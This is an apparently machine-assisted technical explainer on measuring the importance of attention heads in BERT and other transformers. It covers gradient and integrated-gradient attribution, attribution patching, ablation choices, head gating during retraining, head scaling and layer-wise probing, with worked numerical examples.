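Suppose a head raises the difference between the "positive" and "negative" logits on an SST-2 review from 2 to 6. The probability of "positive" rises from 0.881 to 0.998, so the head's true effect is 0.117. The gradient estimate multiplies the slope of the probability curve at 6, which is $p(1-p) = 0.0025$, by the head's contribution of 4. This gives 0.010, about a twelfth of the true effect.

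The curve has flattened out, or saturated, by the time the logit difference reaches 6. Measuring the slope at 2 instead, with the head switched off, gives 0.105 and an estimate of 0.420, which is more than three times too large.

The loss has the same weakness. If "positive" is correct, removing the head raises the loss by 0.124, but the gradient estimate is again 0.010. Examples that BERT classifies correctly and with confidence therefore add very little to $I_h$, which mainly reflects examples that BERT misclassifies or classifies with low confidence. Explaining the logit difference instead of the probability avoids this problem, but the softmax inside each head, the GELU and the tanh in the pooler can also saturate.

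Saturation also makes scores outdated once a head is removed. Suppose a second head had raised the logit difference from -2 to 2. With both heads present, each has an estimated effect of 0.010. Removing one raises the other's estimated effect to 0.420 and its true effect to 0.762. *Greedy-Gnorm* (2026) warns that pruning any head changes the gradients for the rest, so researchers need to recalculate the scores at each step.

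### Averaging along a path

Integrated gradients, the method that Kobayashi and colleagues used for the feed-forward blocks, was designed for this problem. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, average the gradient along a straight path from a baseline $x'$ to the actual input $x$:

$$\text{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

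For the head that raises the logit difference from 2 to 6, the slopes at 2.5, 3.5, 4.5 and 5.5 are 0.070, 0.028, 0.011 and 0.004. Their average times 4 is 0.113, already close to the true 0.117. With more points, the estimate converges on the exact value, because integrating a function's slope gives its total change. For the same reason, the method is complete:

$$\sum_i \text{IG}_i(x) = F(x) - F(x')$$

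Sundararajan and colleagues report using between 20 and 300 gradient calculations per input.

The method also divides the effect of an interaction between the heads involved. In the earlier example of a model that multiplies two head outputs of 1, the removal scores and the gradient-times-value scores each sum to 2. Integrated gradients raises both values together from 0 to 1. The slope for each head equals the other head's current value, which averages 0.5 along the path, so each head gets 0.5 and the scores sum to the model's output of 1.

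This division depends on the path. Turning the first head on before the second would give the second all the credit. Sundararajan and colleagues proved that the straight line is the only single path that always gives equal scores to inputs with interchangeable roles and equal values. Shapley values, which average over all the orders in which inputs could be switched on, also give such inputs equal scores, but they can differ from the straight line's scores. If a model outputs the smaller of two inputs, 1 and 3, and the baseline is zero, integrated gradients give the first input all the credit, whereas Shapley values give each input half. Sundararajan and colleagues admit that the choice between the two methods is somewhat subjective.

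### Attribution scores for attention weights

Hao, Dong and colleagues (2020), in *Self-Attention Attribution*, applied integrated gradients to the attention weights of fine-tuned BERT-base. The method scores every attention weight, such as the one through which "superb" takes information from "acting". For one layer and one input, it works as follows:

1. Record the attention tables $A_1, \ldots, A_{12}$ of the layer's heads.
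2. Multiply all twelve tables by 1/20, run the rest of the model, and calculate the gradient of the class probability $F$ for every weight.
3. Repeat with 2/20, 3/20 and so on up to the actual tables.
4. Average the 20 gradients for each weight and multiply by the weight's actual value.

In symbols, with $\odot$ for multiplication entry by entry:

$$\text{Attr}_h(A) = A_h \odot \frac{1}{20} \sum_{k=1}^{20} \frac{\partial F\big(\tfrac{k}{20} A\big)}{\partial A_h}$$

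A head's importance is the largest score in its table, averaged over 200 held-out examples, where $F$ is the probability of the correct label. Covering all 12 layers takes 240 gradient calculations per example, compared with one for the switch score.

The scores look quite different from the attention weights. In one MNLI pair that BERT classified as a contradiction, one head gave [SEP] large weights, but these received very little credit. Most of the credit went to links between "don't" in the first sentence and "I know" in the second. This agrees with the view that attention to [SEP] is a no-op.

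By completeness, the scores of all the weights in a layer sum to the change in probability between zero attention and normal attention:

$$\sum_{h=1}^{12} \sum_{i,j} \big[\text{Attr}_h(A)\big]_{i,j} \approx F(A) - F(0)$$

Here $F(0)$ is the probability when this layer's attention weights are all zero and the other layers work as usual. If the probability is 0.95 normally and 0.80 without the layer's attention, the scores sum to about 0.15, the difference between the two. The totals for the 12 layers can't be meaningfully added together. The sum is approximate because the rule uses 20 steps. For the saturated logit, the same 20-step rule gives 0.107 instead of 0.117.

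The scores in a head's table sum to the switch derivative averaged along this path, with the probability in place of the loss. This holds because multiplying a head's attention table by $\alpha$ also multiplies the head's output by $\alpha$, so raising $\alpha$ from 0 to 1 turns all twelve switches in the layer from 0 to 1 together.

Hao and colleagues rank heads by their maximum score rather than the sum. A head with a single score of 0.05 therefore ranks above a head with twenty scores of 0.02, although the second contributes eight times as much in total. The maximum also ignores negative scores, so a head that counts strongly against the correct label can look unimportant. Completeness, which holds for the individual weights in a layer, does not extend to the head rankings.

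### The all-zero baseline

Softmax makes each row of attention weights sum to 1, so no sentence can produce the baseline or any other table on the path except the last. At the first step, for example, each row sums to only 0.05.

The baseline removes each head's value bias, so part of the score given to the attention weights comes from restoring a constant vector that doesn't depend on the words they connect.

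Equal weights would be a more realistic baseline, because every table between them and the actual weights has rows that sum to 1. The scores would then measure how much the heads' uneven attention contributes to the output. A head that always spreads its attention evenly would score zero, even if the average it computes is useful. *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (2022) describes another option, averaging over many baselines, which makes the scores sum to the output minus the average output at the baselines. For BERT, the baselines could be attention tables from other inputs of the same length.

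The zero baseline is less extreme than it may seem, because the residual connection still supplies most of each vector. It is also the right comparison for pruning, which sets a head's output to zero.

### Pruning by attribution score

Hao and colleagues compared their ranking with two others by removing heads in order, starting with the least important. One ranked heads by the switch score, and the other by how much accuracy fell when each head was removed alone. The accuracy ranking did much worse. With 200 examples, accuracy can change only in steps of half a percentage point, so that ranking probably contains many ties.

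On MNLI with only 10% of the heads left (about 14 of 144), accuracy was about 60% with the attribution scores and about 40% with the switch score, which is not far above guessing. Hao and colleagues describe the two methods as competitive overall, so this 20-point gap is not typical. It also occurs when pruning has already lowered accuracy by more than 20 points from the full model's. One possible reason is that the path includes states in which all the heads in a layer are weak. A heavily pruned model resembles these states more than it resembles the full model, which is the only place the switch score measures a gradient.

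Hao and colleagues also kept only the two highest-scoring heads in each layer and got nearly 97% accuracy, which is higher than BERT-base normally reaches on any of the four tasks in the study. They had chosen the heads using the correct labels, which probably explains the improvement.

Hao and colleagues provide more convincing evidence from a test on new inputs. They took the word patterns with the highest attribution scores from 3,000 examples and inserted them into other examples. Adding "with" and "math" to the second sentence of MNLI pairs reduced accuracy on the entailment class from 82.87% to 0.8%, so the scores had identified connections that BERT relies on far too heavily. Because these were the best patterns from a large search, the result doesn't show how reliable an ordinary score is.

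### Attribution patching

Activation patching avoids the zero baseline by replacing a component's output $z_c$ with $z'_c$, its output on a different input. For the review "the plot is thin but the acting is superb", the second input could be the same sentence with "terrible" in place of "superb". Each component needs its own run, however. Attribution patching estimates the results from a gradient:

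$$F(z'_c) - F(z_c) \approx (z'_c - z_c) \cdot \frac{\partial F}{\partial z_c}$$

Two forward passes give the outputs on both inputs, and one backward pass gives the gradients for all components. If $z'_c$ is zero and $F$ is the loss, the right-hand side is the switch derivative with its sign reversed, so the switch score is a special case of attribution patching.

BERT-base has only 144 heads, so researchers can patch them all, but gradient scoring is useful for larger models and smaller components. In *AtP*, Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) calculate that a 1,024-token prompt gives the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla 2.7 billion neuron activations to test. *Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control* (2026) used gradient scoring to find heads that respond to spatial relations such as "on top of" in a model that handles images and text.

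Kramár and colleagues identify two ways in which attribution patching misses important components. The first is saturated attention. Suppose a head splits its attention between two tokens, and the raw score for "superb" is 6 higher than the other, giving it a weight of 0.998. If patching a key makes the scores equal, the weight falls to 0.5, but the gradient-based estimate is a drop of only 0.015. They correct this by recalculating the softmax exactly and using the gradient only from the attention weights onwards. For all queries and keys together, this takes less compute than two extra forward passes.

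The second problem is that a component's direct and indirect effects can nearly cancel. If the direct effect is 1.00 and the indirect effect is -0.95, the total is 0.05. A 5% error in the indirect effect can reduce the estimate to 0.0025, one-twentieth of the true value. Kramár and colleagues reduce this risk by blocking the gradient through one layer at a time and averaging the absolute values of the resulting estimates. They then run actual patching on the highest-scoring components to remove false alarms, and patch random groups of the others to check for important ones they missed.

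Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, measured the errors in text-generating models with up to 9 billion parameters. For the five components with the largest true effects, they expressed the average error as a percentage of the range of true effects. This percentage varied from 7% to 69% across 14 combinations of model and task. In the "names" task below, the model must identify who receives something in a sentence.

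| Model and task | Attribution patching | Integrated gradients, 10 steps |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, names | 18.1% | 3.3% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, names | 14.8% | 3.2% |
| Pythia-410M, names | 22.3% | 17.3% |
| Gemma-2-2B, facts | 51.7% | 40.6% |
| Pythia-410M, facts | 68.7% | 63.9% |

One GPT-2 head had the seventh-largest true effect but ranked only 27th by attribution patching, which underestimated its effect by a factor of 4.4.

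Integrated gradients still leaves large errors, which is odd because, by completeness, its estimate for one head should approach the true effect as the number of steps grows. On the Pythia-410M names task, 35 steps did no better than 10, so part of the measured error may come from something other than curvature.

Zhang and Wang also propose a correction that needs less computation and uses the gradient's rate of change. With $\delta = z'_c - z_c$ and $H$ as the matrix of second derivatives, they add $\frac{1}{2}\delta^\top H \delta$ to the estimate. If this term is large relative to the original estimate, they treat the estimate as unreliable. For the saturated logit, the ratio is 2.0, far above their threshold of 0.3, so the check correctly flags the problem. However, the corrected estimate is 0.029, only a quarter of the true 0.117. Repeating the correction in several small steps along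 the path works better, and with five steps the error on GPT-2's names task falls to 3.0%.

*Whose Effect Is It?* (November 2026) still lists the accuracy of the gradient approximation as an open problem. It finds that gradients taken at the midpoint between the two states give a more accurate approximation than gradients taken at the starting point. For the saturated logit, the midpoint gives 0.071 and the starting point gives 0.010.

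### Agreement with direct interventions on heads

Maka, Semerci and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Attention Head Analysis via Gradient-Based Attribution in Context-Aware Machine Translation*, compared gradient scores with the effects of directly changing a head's attention. When a model translates "it" into German, the correct pronoun depends on the gender of a noun that may be in an earlier sentence. The researchers forced a head to put 99% of its attention on a chosen link, such as the one from the pronoun to that noun, and measured whether the model more often gave the correct translation a higher probability than the incorrect ones.

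A full search of the 1.7-billion-parameter model EuroLLM takes 3,840 such tests, one for each combination of its 384 heads and ten kinds of link. The gradient score estimates their results by measuring how sensitive the loss is to the attention weight on each link.

The rankings depended heavily on the choice of loss. Maka and colleagues scored them by average precision, which is 1 when every combination that clearly improves accuracy comes first. With the ordinary loss, $-\log p$ for the correct word, average precision was below 0.04 in six of seven settings. With a loss that compares the correct word with its strongest incorrect alternative, and counts only examples the model gets wrong, average precision was between 0.45 and 0.68. The ordinary loss also falls when a head raises the correct word's probability at the expense of words that were never among the alternatives.

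Even with the better loss, the correlation between gradient and change in accuracy was only 0.05 to 0.42 over all combinations, but it was 0.62 to 0.88 among those that improved accuracy. The difference makes sense because forcing attention onto one word reduces attention to others, and the gradient for the first word doesn't measure the effect of that reduction.

The gradient on a single example was unreliable because it could change sign as Maka and colleagues raised an attention weight from 0.01 to 0.99, but the average over the dataset changed steadily. They therefore used gradients only to choose the top 3% of combinations and tested those directly, which reduced computation by more than 96%. On the names task, where they measured the difference between two logits instead of accuracy, the correlation over all combinations was 0.67.

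## Removing heads to see what breaks

Gradient scores estimate what would happen if a head were missing. Ablation tests it directly: researchers switch a head off, or replace its output, and run the model again. A head's effect is the difference in performance $P$:

$$\Delta_h = P(\text{full model}) - P(\text{model without head } h)$$

"Without head $h$" is hard to define because the rest of the calculation needs some vector in place of the head's output. The result depends on which vector the researcher chooses.

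### What to put in a head's place

Suppose a head's only effect is to add a number to the "positive" logit. It adds 3.4 for positive reviews and 3.0 for negative ones, and the dataset has equal numbers of each. For a positive review, four common replacements give these results:

| Ablation | What replaces the head's output | Change in the logit |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | zeros | -3.4 |
| Mean | its average over the dataset | -0.2 |
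| Resample | its output on a random review | 0 or -0.4 |
| Counterfactual | its output on the same review with "terrible" for "superb" | -0.4 |

Zero ablation makes this head look vital, while mean ablation makes it look almost useless. Most of what the head adds is a constant, which zero ablation removes and the other methods keep. Real heads in BERT also add constants, such as those from their value biases.

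Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, distinguish two ways that replacing a head's output can do damage. Deletion removes the information the head carried about the input, and only this damage reflects what the head contributed. Spoofing gives later layers false or contradictory information. For example, if a review contains "superb" but one head's output comes from a review containing "terrible", later layers receive evidence of both words, a combination that training may never have produced.

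To keep spoofing low, Li and Janson replace the head's output with the constant vector $a^*$ that does the least damage, which they find by gradient descent. Let $g(a)$ be the average damage when the head always outputs $a$, measured against the original model's own predictions. If a method draws its replacement $A$ without regard to the input, its damage is an average of $g$ over different constants, and an average can't be lower than the minimum:

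$$\Delta = \mathbb{E}_A\big[g(A)\big] \;\geq\; \min_a g(a) = \Delta_{\text{opt}}$$

Neither replacement contains information about the input, so any damage beyond $\Delta_{\text{opt}}$ comes from spoofing. Li and Janson measured how much there is in GPT-2 small on the task of naming who receives something in a sentence. They scored every head and feed-forward block with each method:

| Replacement | Rank correlation with counterfactual ablation | Optimal damage as a share of this method's damage (median) |
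|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.590 | 11.1% |
| Mean | 0.825 | 33.0% |
| Resample | 0.828 | 17.7% |
| Optimal constant | 0.907 | 100% |

For the median component, almost nine tenths of the damage from zero ablation came from the zeros themselves. The ranking of components also changed, so zero ablation distorts more than the size of the damage. This also affects the search for a small part of a model that can still do a task. In *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024), the researchers had to keep more components with zero ablation than with mean ablation.

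Counterfactual ablation is the most specific test, since it changes only the information that matters for the task. But it needs pairs of inputs that match almost word for word. These are easy to write when the only change is from "superb" to "terrible", but much harder to write for most real text. The replacement output also carries information about the rest of the sentence, so the ablation removes only part of the head's contribution.

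### One head at a time

Michel and colleagues always removed a head by replacing its output with zeros. Their best-known result comes from an English-to-French translation model, not from BERT. Its encoder, the part that reads the English sentence, has 96 heads in six layers. With no heads removed, the model scored 36.05 BLEU, a measure from 0 to 100 of how closely a translation's word sequences match a human reference.

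Michel and colleagues removed each of the 96 heads one at a time. Only eight removals changed the score by a statistically significant amount, and four of those raised it. The largest fall was 0.53 points, and the significant gains were between 0.15 and 0.24. Because the test used a 1% threshold, about one of the eight could be a false positive.

For BERT-base fine-tuned on MNLI, the study also found that removing a single head usually barely changed accuracy and sometimes raised it. The heads that mattered most on MNLI's matched validation pairs also tended to matter on the mismatched pairs. The effects on the two sets had a correlation above 0.5, so the differences between heads are not just noise.

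Replacing a head's output with zeros usually overstates the head's importance, so the choice of replacement can't easily explain why so many heads looked dispensable. A less disruptive replacement would probably have made even more heads look dispensable.

Michel and colleagues next removed all but the best of the twelve heads in one BERT layer at a time, leaving the other layers intact. Accuracy did not fall significantly for any layer. It rose slightly when they pruned layer 2, 7 or 10, and fell most when they pruned layer 9 (0.96 points) or layer 8 (0.72 points). The result held when they chose the best head using training examples instead of the validation set.

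However, finding no significant loss doesn't show that there was no loss. The validation set has about 9,800 pairs. If the test treated the two models' results as independent, a difference would have to be about 1.3 points to be significant at the 1% level, so the fall of almost a point in layer 9 could be real.

Some layers in the translation model need several heads. Keeping only the best head in its last layer of encoder-decoder attention, which brings information from the source sentence into the translation, lowered its BLEU score by 13.56 points.

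### Removing many heads together

The effects of removing heads from different layers of BERT don't simply add up. The accuracy changes for the individual layers sum to a fall of only about 3.3 points, but removing eleven heads from each of the twelve layers at once lowers accuracy far more.

Michel and colleagues removed BERT's heads 10% at a time, starting with those with the lowest gradient scores, without retraining the model. On MNLI, they could remove about 40% of the heads (58 of 144) before accuracy fell noticeably, but removing more made it drop sharply. A head that is dispensable while the others are present can therefore become essential once they are removed.

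The limit on how many heads can be removed depends on the task. It was about 50% for judging whether sentences are grammatical and for recognizing paraphrases, about 60% for SST-2, where one word often determines the label, and only 20% for the translation model.

Some later accounts give much higher figures. Kadem and Zheng, for example, write that the study showed that 70% to 90% of BERT's heads could be removed with minimal loss. The original paper's highest figure for BERT is 60%.

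The number of heads that can be removed also depends on how much accuracy loss is acceptable. *Greedy-Gnorm* pruned BERT's encoder from 85.05 million to 62.03 million parameters. At about 197,000 parameters per head, this means it removed 117 of the 144 heads, or 81%. Accuracy fell from 96.82% to 90.08%, which the paper calls competitive, though the error rate more than tripled.

Pruning a given percentage of heads cuts running time by a smaller percentage, because the feed-forward blocks remain. When Michel and colleagues removed half of BERT's heads, the model processed large batches 17.5% faster and single examples at almost the same speed.

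### Which heads matter for translation

Removal experiments show which heads a model needs, but not what those heads do. *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention* (Voita, Talbot and colleagues, 2019) studies both questions in models that translate English into Russian, German or French. Each encoder has 48 heads, eight in each of six layers.

They first ranked the heads with layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), starting from the logit of the word that the model prefers. If a value $v$ is a weighted sum of earlier values, each earlier value $u$ receives credit in proportion to what it supplied:

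$$r_u = \sum_v \frac{W_{u,v}\,u}{\sum_{u'} W_{u',v}\,u'}\; r_v$$

The shares of credit become extreme when large terms nearly cancel. For example, if a value with a credit of 0.6 is the sum of 4 and -3.9, the two terms receive credits of 24 and -23.4. Voita and colleagues also ignored the nonlinear functions in the feed-forward blocks, so the ranking is approximate.

A head's score is the total credit of the numbers in its output, normalized within its layer and averaged over all the words the model generates. In each layer, a few heads scored much higher than the rest. Most of them had one of three roles:

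- **Positional:** the largest attention weight falls on the previous word, or on the next word, at least 90% of the time.
- **Syntactic:** the largest weight falls on a grammatically related word at least 10% more accurately than a guess based on the most common relative position.
- **Rare words:** the head attends to the least frequent words in the sentence.

The syntactic roles were subjects, direct objects, adjectives and adverbs. In the English-to-Russian model trained on news and similar text, the best head found a verb's direct object 78% of the time, compared with 41% for the positional guess. For adjectives the gap could be as small as 74% to 72%, for the same reason as in BERT: an adjective and its noun are usually side by side.

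The heads' roles also depended on the training data. On film subtitles, the best head for finding a verb's subject was right 77% of the time, compared with 45% on the other text. Subtitles contain many more subjects such as "I" and "you", so Voita and colleagues suggest that choosing the right Russian verb form requires more attention to the subject.

The rare-word head ranked highest in the first layer of every model. In the subtitle model, it attended most to one of the two rarest words in 83% of sentences containing an uncommon word. It spread its attention more widely than other important heads, so ranking heads by how sharply they focus would have missed it.

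### Closing heads during retraining

To find out whether the remaining heads mattered too, Voita and colleagues multiplied each head's output by a gate $g_h$ between 0 and 1 and trained the model to close as many gates as possible. The number of open gates doesn't work as a training signal because it changes in whole steps and gives no useful gradient.

They therefore made each gate random and trained its probability of being closed. A gate's value starts as a random number between 0 and 1. The method stretches this range slightly at both ends, for example to between -0.1 and 1.1, and then sets anything below 0 to 0 and anything above 1 to 1. The gate can then be exactly closed or exactly open, and its probabilities still change smoothly during training. The full objective is

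$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{translation}} + \lambda \sum_h \big(1 - P(g_h = 0)\big)$$

The sum is the expected number of gates that are not closed, and $\lambda$ is the penalty for each one. Roughly, a head's gate stays open only if closing it would raise the translation loss by more than $\lambda$. By the end of training, almost every gate was either fully open or fully closed, so the randomness was no longer needed.

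Voita and colleagues started from a fully trained model and retrained the encoder along with the gates. They froze the decoder, the part that writes the translation, so that it could not compensate for the closed heads. Removing 38 of the 48 encoder heads lowered BLEU by only 0.15. On subtitles, removing 44 lowered it by 0.25. This left four heads for six layers, so at least two layers had no attention, and information could not pass between words there.

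Heads with clear roles survived longest. The subtitle model still had every role when 17 heads were left. With fewer heads, some roles moved to other heads, and positional heads began to track grammatical relations as well. Kadem and Zheng, by contrast, list positional heads among the least important.

### What retraining changes

Michel and colleagues also pruned the encoder heads of their translation model separately, which allows a rough comparison with the retrained model. With 20% of these heads left and no retraining, their model scored around 30 BLEU, about 6 points below its full score. The retrained model lost 0.15 points with 21% of its encoder heads left. The models also differ in language and size, but these differences are unlikely to explain most of the gap.

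A simple example shows why retraining helps so much. Suppose two heads each add 1 to a logit when a review contains praise, and the model answers "positive" if the total exceeds 1.5. Removing either head leaves a total of 1, so the model answers wrongly. Retraining can fix this by doubling the remaining head's output matrix. It can also restore a constant that the removed head supplied, or give the remaining head a new role.

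Pruning without retraining therefore measures how many heads the model needs with its existing weights, while pruning with retraining measures how many are enough once those weights can adjust. The original model may still have used the other 38 encoder heads, even though ten are enough for translation.

When Voita and colleagues pruned all three kinds of attention in the English-to-Russian model, leaving 26 of 144 heads, its score fell from 29.6 BLEU to 28.90. A model with the same arrangement of heads, trained from random weights, reached only 28.41. The larger model had evidently learned something that was hard to learn with few heads, even though few heads were enough to carry it out.

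The survival of heads with clear roles is good evidence that translation benefits from those roles. It is weaker evidence about particular heads in the original model, since some roles moved to other heads during pruning. The finding also doesn't fully carry over to BERT, where many heads that survive pruning have no clear linguistic pattern. *A Primer in BERTology* points out that the removal studies depend on the assumption that particular knowledge is located in particular heads or layers. If several heads share a piece of knowledge, removing them one at a time will not reveal it.

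### Helpful, harmful and irrelevant heads

In *Causal Head Gating*, Nam, Conklin and colleagues (2025) used gates like those in the translation study but kept all the model's weights frozen, so the results describe the model as it is. They applied the method to four versions of Llama 3 with 1 to 8 billion parameters.

With frozen weights, a gate may be open because its head helps, or because the head has no effect and nothing pushed the gate shut. Nam and colleagues distinguish these cases by fitting the gates twice from the same starting point, once with a slight push towards 1, which gives $G^+$, and once with a slight push towards 0, which gives $G^-$. The push is weak enough that it decides the outcome only for heads that barely affect the task.

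| Type of head | $G^+$ | $G^-$ | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful | high | high | $G^-$ |
| Harmful | low | low | $1 - G^+$ |
| Irrelevant | high | low | $G^+ \times (1 - G^-)$ |

The labels were tested by switching heads off in order of score. Removing helpful heads lowered the probability of the correct answer, removing harmful heads raised it, and removing irrelevant heads changed it little. The other gates were set to $G^+$, close to the conditions under which the scores were fitted, so the test doesn't show that the labels hold when a different set of heads is open.

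On tests of grammar, 63.0% of heads were irrelevant, compared with 64.6% on tests of common sense, and about a quarter were helpful on each. In mathematics, 39.0% were irrelevant and 52.6% were helpful. This matches the pattern in BERT, which can lose more heads on simpler tasks without performing much worse.

The labels changed a great deal when Nam and colleagues repeated the fit ten times on the same models with different random seeds. The table gives the range across the four models:

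| Task | Heads helpful in all ten fits | Heads helpful in at least one fit |
|---|---|---|
| Grammar | 0.7% to 1.5% | 67.9% to 72.8% |
| Common sense | 3.0% to 18.7% | 56.6% to 75.4% |
| Mathematics | 18.3% to 38.3% | 74.4% to 81.1% |

The models contain many sets of heads that are each enough for the task, and each fit finds one of them. An "irrelevant" head is therefore one that the model can do without, given the other heads that stayed open. The "harmful" label is even less stable. On grammar, more than half of the heads were harmful in at least one fit, but at most 0.2% were harmful in all ten. The four translation heads whose removal raised the BLEU score may likewise have been harmful only in combination with the other 92.

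A variant of the method looks for heads that a model needs when a task is presented one way but not another. The researchers trained gates to keep a model's ability to infer a task from ten examples while destroying its ability to follow a written instruction. They trained the gates on five tasks and tested them on a sixth, turning singular nouns into plurals. Accuracy with an instruction fell from 98% to 0%, but accuracy with examples fell only to 92%. Gates trained to do the reverse, destroying learning from examples while keeping instruction following, were less selective and also reduced accuracy with an instruction to 21%.

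### Interpretable heads in a single-cell model

A study of a biological model seems to show that interpretable heads can matter less than random ones. Kendiukhov (2026), in *Systematic Evaluation of Single-Cell Foundation Model Interpretability Reveals Attention Captures Co-Expression*, tested a version of Geneformer with 324 heads in 18 layers. Geneformer is a BERT-style model whose tokens are genes instead of words.

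Some of these heads put high weights on pairs of genes in which one is known to regulate the other. Kendiukhov ranked all the heads by how well their attention matched a database of such pairs, then zeroed the top-ranked ones. He measured how this affected a score for predicting which genes change when an experiment suppresses another gene. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

| Heads removed | Score |
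|---|---|
| None | 0.704 |
| 20 best "regulatory" heads | 0.703 |
| 50 best "regulatory" heads | 0.701 |
| 20 random heads | 0.697 |

Only the random removal caused a significant drop. Kendiukhov concludes that the regulatory heads are less causally important than random heads.

The evidence for this is weak. A fall of 0.007 is tiny, and removing 50 random heads caused no significant drop. The significance test also compares results across 280 experiments for one particular set of 20 heads, so it doesn't show that random sets in general do more damage.

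A bigger problem may be how the score was computed. The baseline of 0.704 equals the score Kendiukhov reports for predictions read from the attention weights in layer 13. If the removal test also used those weights, removing anything later in the model could not have changed the result. His other tests fit this explanation. The score stayed at exactly 0.704 when he removed every head in layer 14 or the feed-forward blocks in layers 13 to 15, but it fell when he removed the feed-forward block in layer 8. Attention matches known regulation best in the late layers, so many of the chosen heads were probably too late in the model for their removal to affect the score.

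In a separate check, disrupting these heads changed the model's output logits 23 times as much as disrupting the same number of random heads, which suggests that these heads do affect what the model computes. The study therefore doesn't establish that interpretable heads are unimportant. It still gives good reason not to treat a head's attention as a map of gene regulation, because simple statistics, such as how much a gene's activity varies, predicted the experimental results better.

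### Turning heads up and down

Ablation multiplies a head's output by 0, but researchers can also use other multipliers. In *From Concepts to Components*, Su, Kempe and Ullrich (2025) look for the heads responsible for a chosen concept and multiply their outputs by a single number $s$.

They start with a vector that represents the concept. One way to get it is to average the model's internal vectors over texts that involve the concept. They then compute how closely each head's output points in the same direction, using the cosine similarity averaged over those texts, and select the 3 to 10 heads that match best. In a layer with a selected set of heads $M$, the running sum $r$ becomes

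$$r_l = r_{l-1} + \sum_{h \notin M} a_{l,h} + s \sum_{h \in M} a_{l,h} + m_l$$

where $a_{l,h}$ is a head's output and $m_l$ is the feed-forward output. Cosine similarity ignores length, so a head that adds a very short vector can still rank highly. The test of the selection is whether scaling the heads has the intended effect.

For the concept "French", Su and colleagues selected 5 of the 208 heads in Google's 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2. All 5 were in the later layers. When they asked the model 3,188 questions in French, it normally replied in French 85.35% of the time. With $s = -1$, it did so only 1.66% of the time, and in the example they give, it switched to English.

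A multiplier of -1 is a stronger intervention than removal because it takes away the heads' contribution and then subtracts it again, pushing the model away from French. The result shows that these five heads can control the language of the reply, but removing them might have had a smaller effect.

The interventions can also affect more than the intended concept. After the researchers reversed the "San Francisco" heads, the model listed New York City and London among five cities in California. Multiplying the same heads by 10,000 made the model repeat "San Francisco".

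Amplifying heads selected for step-by-step reasoning gave small gains on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems. Llama 3.1 8B improved from 84.61% to 85.44% with a multiplier of $s = 1.4$, and Gemma 7B from 54.36% to 56.71% with $s = 1.2$. The test has 1,319 problems, so Llama's gain is about 11 more correct answers and could be chance. Su and colleagues also searched for the best multiplier and used 100 of the test questions, without their answers, to select the heads.

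Their experiment on images is closer to BERT, because the image classifier also classifies from a final [CLS] vector. The concept vector for each label was the classifier's row of weights for that label. Turning down three heads, mostly in the last layers, could reduce accuracy on the chosen label to 0% while the model still recognized most other things. This method of selecting heads would need adjusting for a BERT sentiment classifier, because the pooler comes between the final [CLS] vector and the classifier's weights, so a head's output and the "positive" row can't be compared directly.

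## What information each layer holds

Removal experiments don't reveal what information a layer's vectors contain, so researchers usually train a probe on the vectors while keeping BERT frozen. If a probe can identify "acting" as a noun from its layer 3 vector, the vector contains that information in a readable form. Repeating the test at every layer gives an estimate of the depth at which each property becomes readable.

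Tenney, Das and Pavlick (2019), in *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline*, examined which of BERT's layers hold information about eight linguistic properties. They wanted to know whether the layers follow the same sequence as the pipeline in older language software, which tagged parts of speech, parsed the sentence, picked out names, and only then worked out who did what to whom.

### Two measures of depth

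Each probe receives the vectors for one or two stretches of text and predicts a label. For parts of speech, it receives a single word. For coreference, it receives two mentions, such as "Anna" and "she", and predicts whether they refer to the same person. The other six tasks cover phrase types, grammatical dependencies, named entities, semantic roles (who does what to whom), finer properties of those roles, and relations between entities.

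The first measure lets the probe choose its own layers. For each token $i$, the probe receives a weighted average of the token's vectors from all $L$ layers, with the input embeddings as layer 0:

$$m_i = \gamma \sum_{\ell=0}^{L} s_\ell\, h_i^{(\ell)}, \qquad s = \text{softmax}(a)$$

Training adjusts the numbers in $a$ and the scale $\gamma$ along with the probe. The weights $s_\ell$ sum to 1, so they have an average layer, which Tenney and colleagues call the centre of gravity:

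$$E_s = \sum_{\ell=0}^{L} \ell\, s_\ell$$

These weights show where the probe gets its information when every layer is available, but not where that information first appears. The probe may give layer 15 more weight than layer 5 even if layer 5 would have been nearly as good.

The second measure therefore adds layers one at a time. The probe $P^{(\ell)}$ can use only layers 0 to $\ell$, and $\Delta_\ell$ is the improvement from adding layer $\ell$. The expected layer is the average layer number, weighted by these improvements:

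$$\Delta_\ell = \text{Score}(P^{(\ell)}) - \text{Score}(P^{(\ell-1)}), \qquad E_\Delta = \frac{\sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \ell\, \Delta_\ell}{\sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \Delta_\ell}$$

Here are invented scores for a model with four layers:

| Task | Layer 0 | Up to 1 | Up to 2 | Up to 3 | Up to 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parts of speech | 80 | 90 | 94 | 95 | 95 |
| Coreference | 60 | 62 | 66 | 74 | 80 |

The improvements for parts of speech are 10, 4, 1 and 0, so the expected layer is $(1 \times 10 + 2 \times 4 + 3 \times 1)/15 = 1.4$. For coreference they are 2, 4, 8 and 6, which gives $58/20 = 2.9$.

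The expected layer excludes what the probe can already do at layer 0, so in this example it describes only the last 15 points of a part-of-speech score of 95. It is also an average, so the score need not rise at that depth. If a score rose by 10 points in layer 1 and by another 10 in layer 4, the expected layer would be 2.5, although layers 2 and 3 added nothing.

### From parts of speech to coreference

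*BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline* gives the overall order across layers as parts of speech, parsing, named entities, semantic roles and coreference, the same order as in older language-processing software. In the 24-layer BERT-large, the expected layer rises from about 3 for parts of speech to about 9 for coreference.

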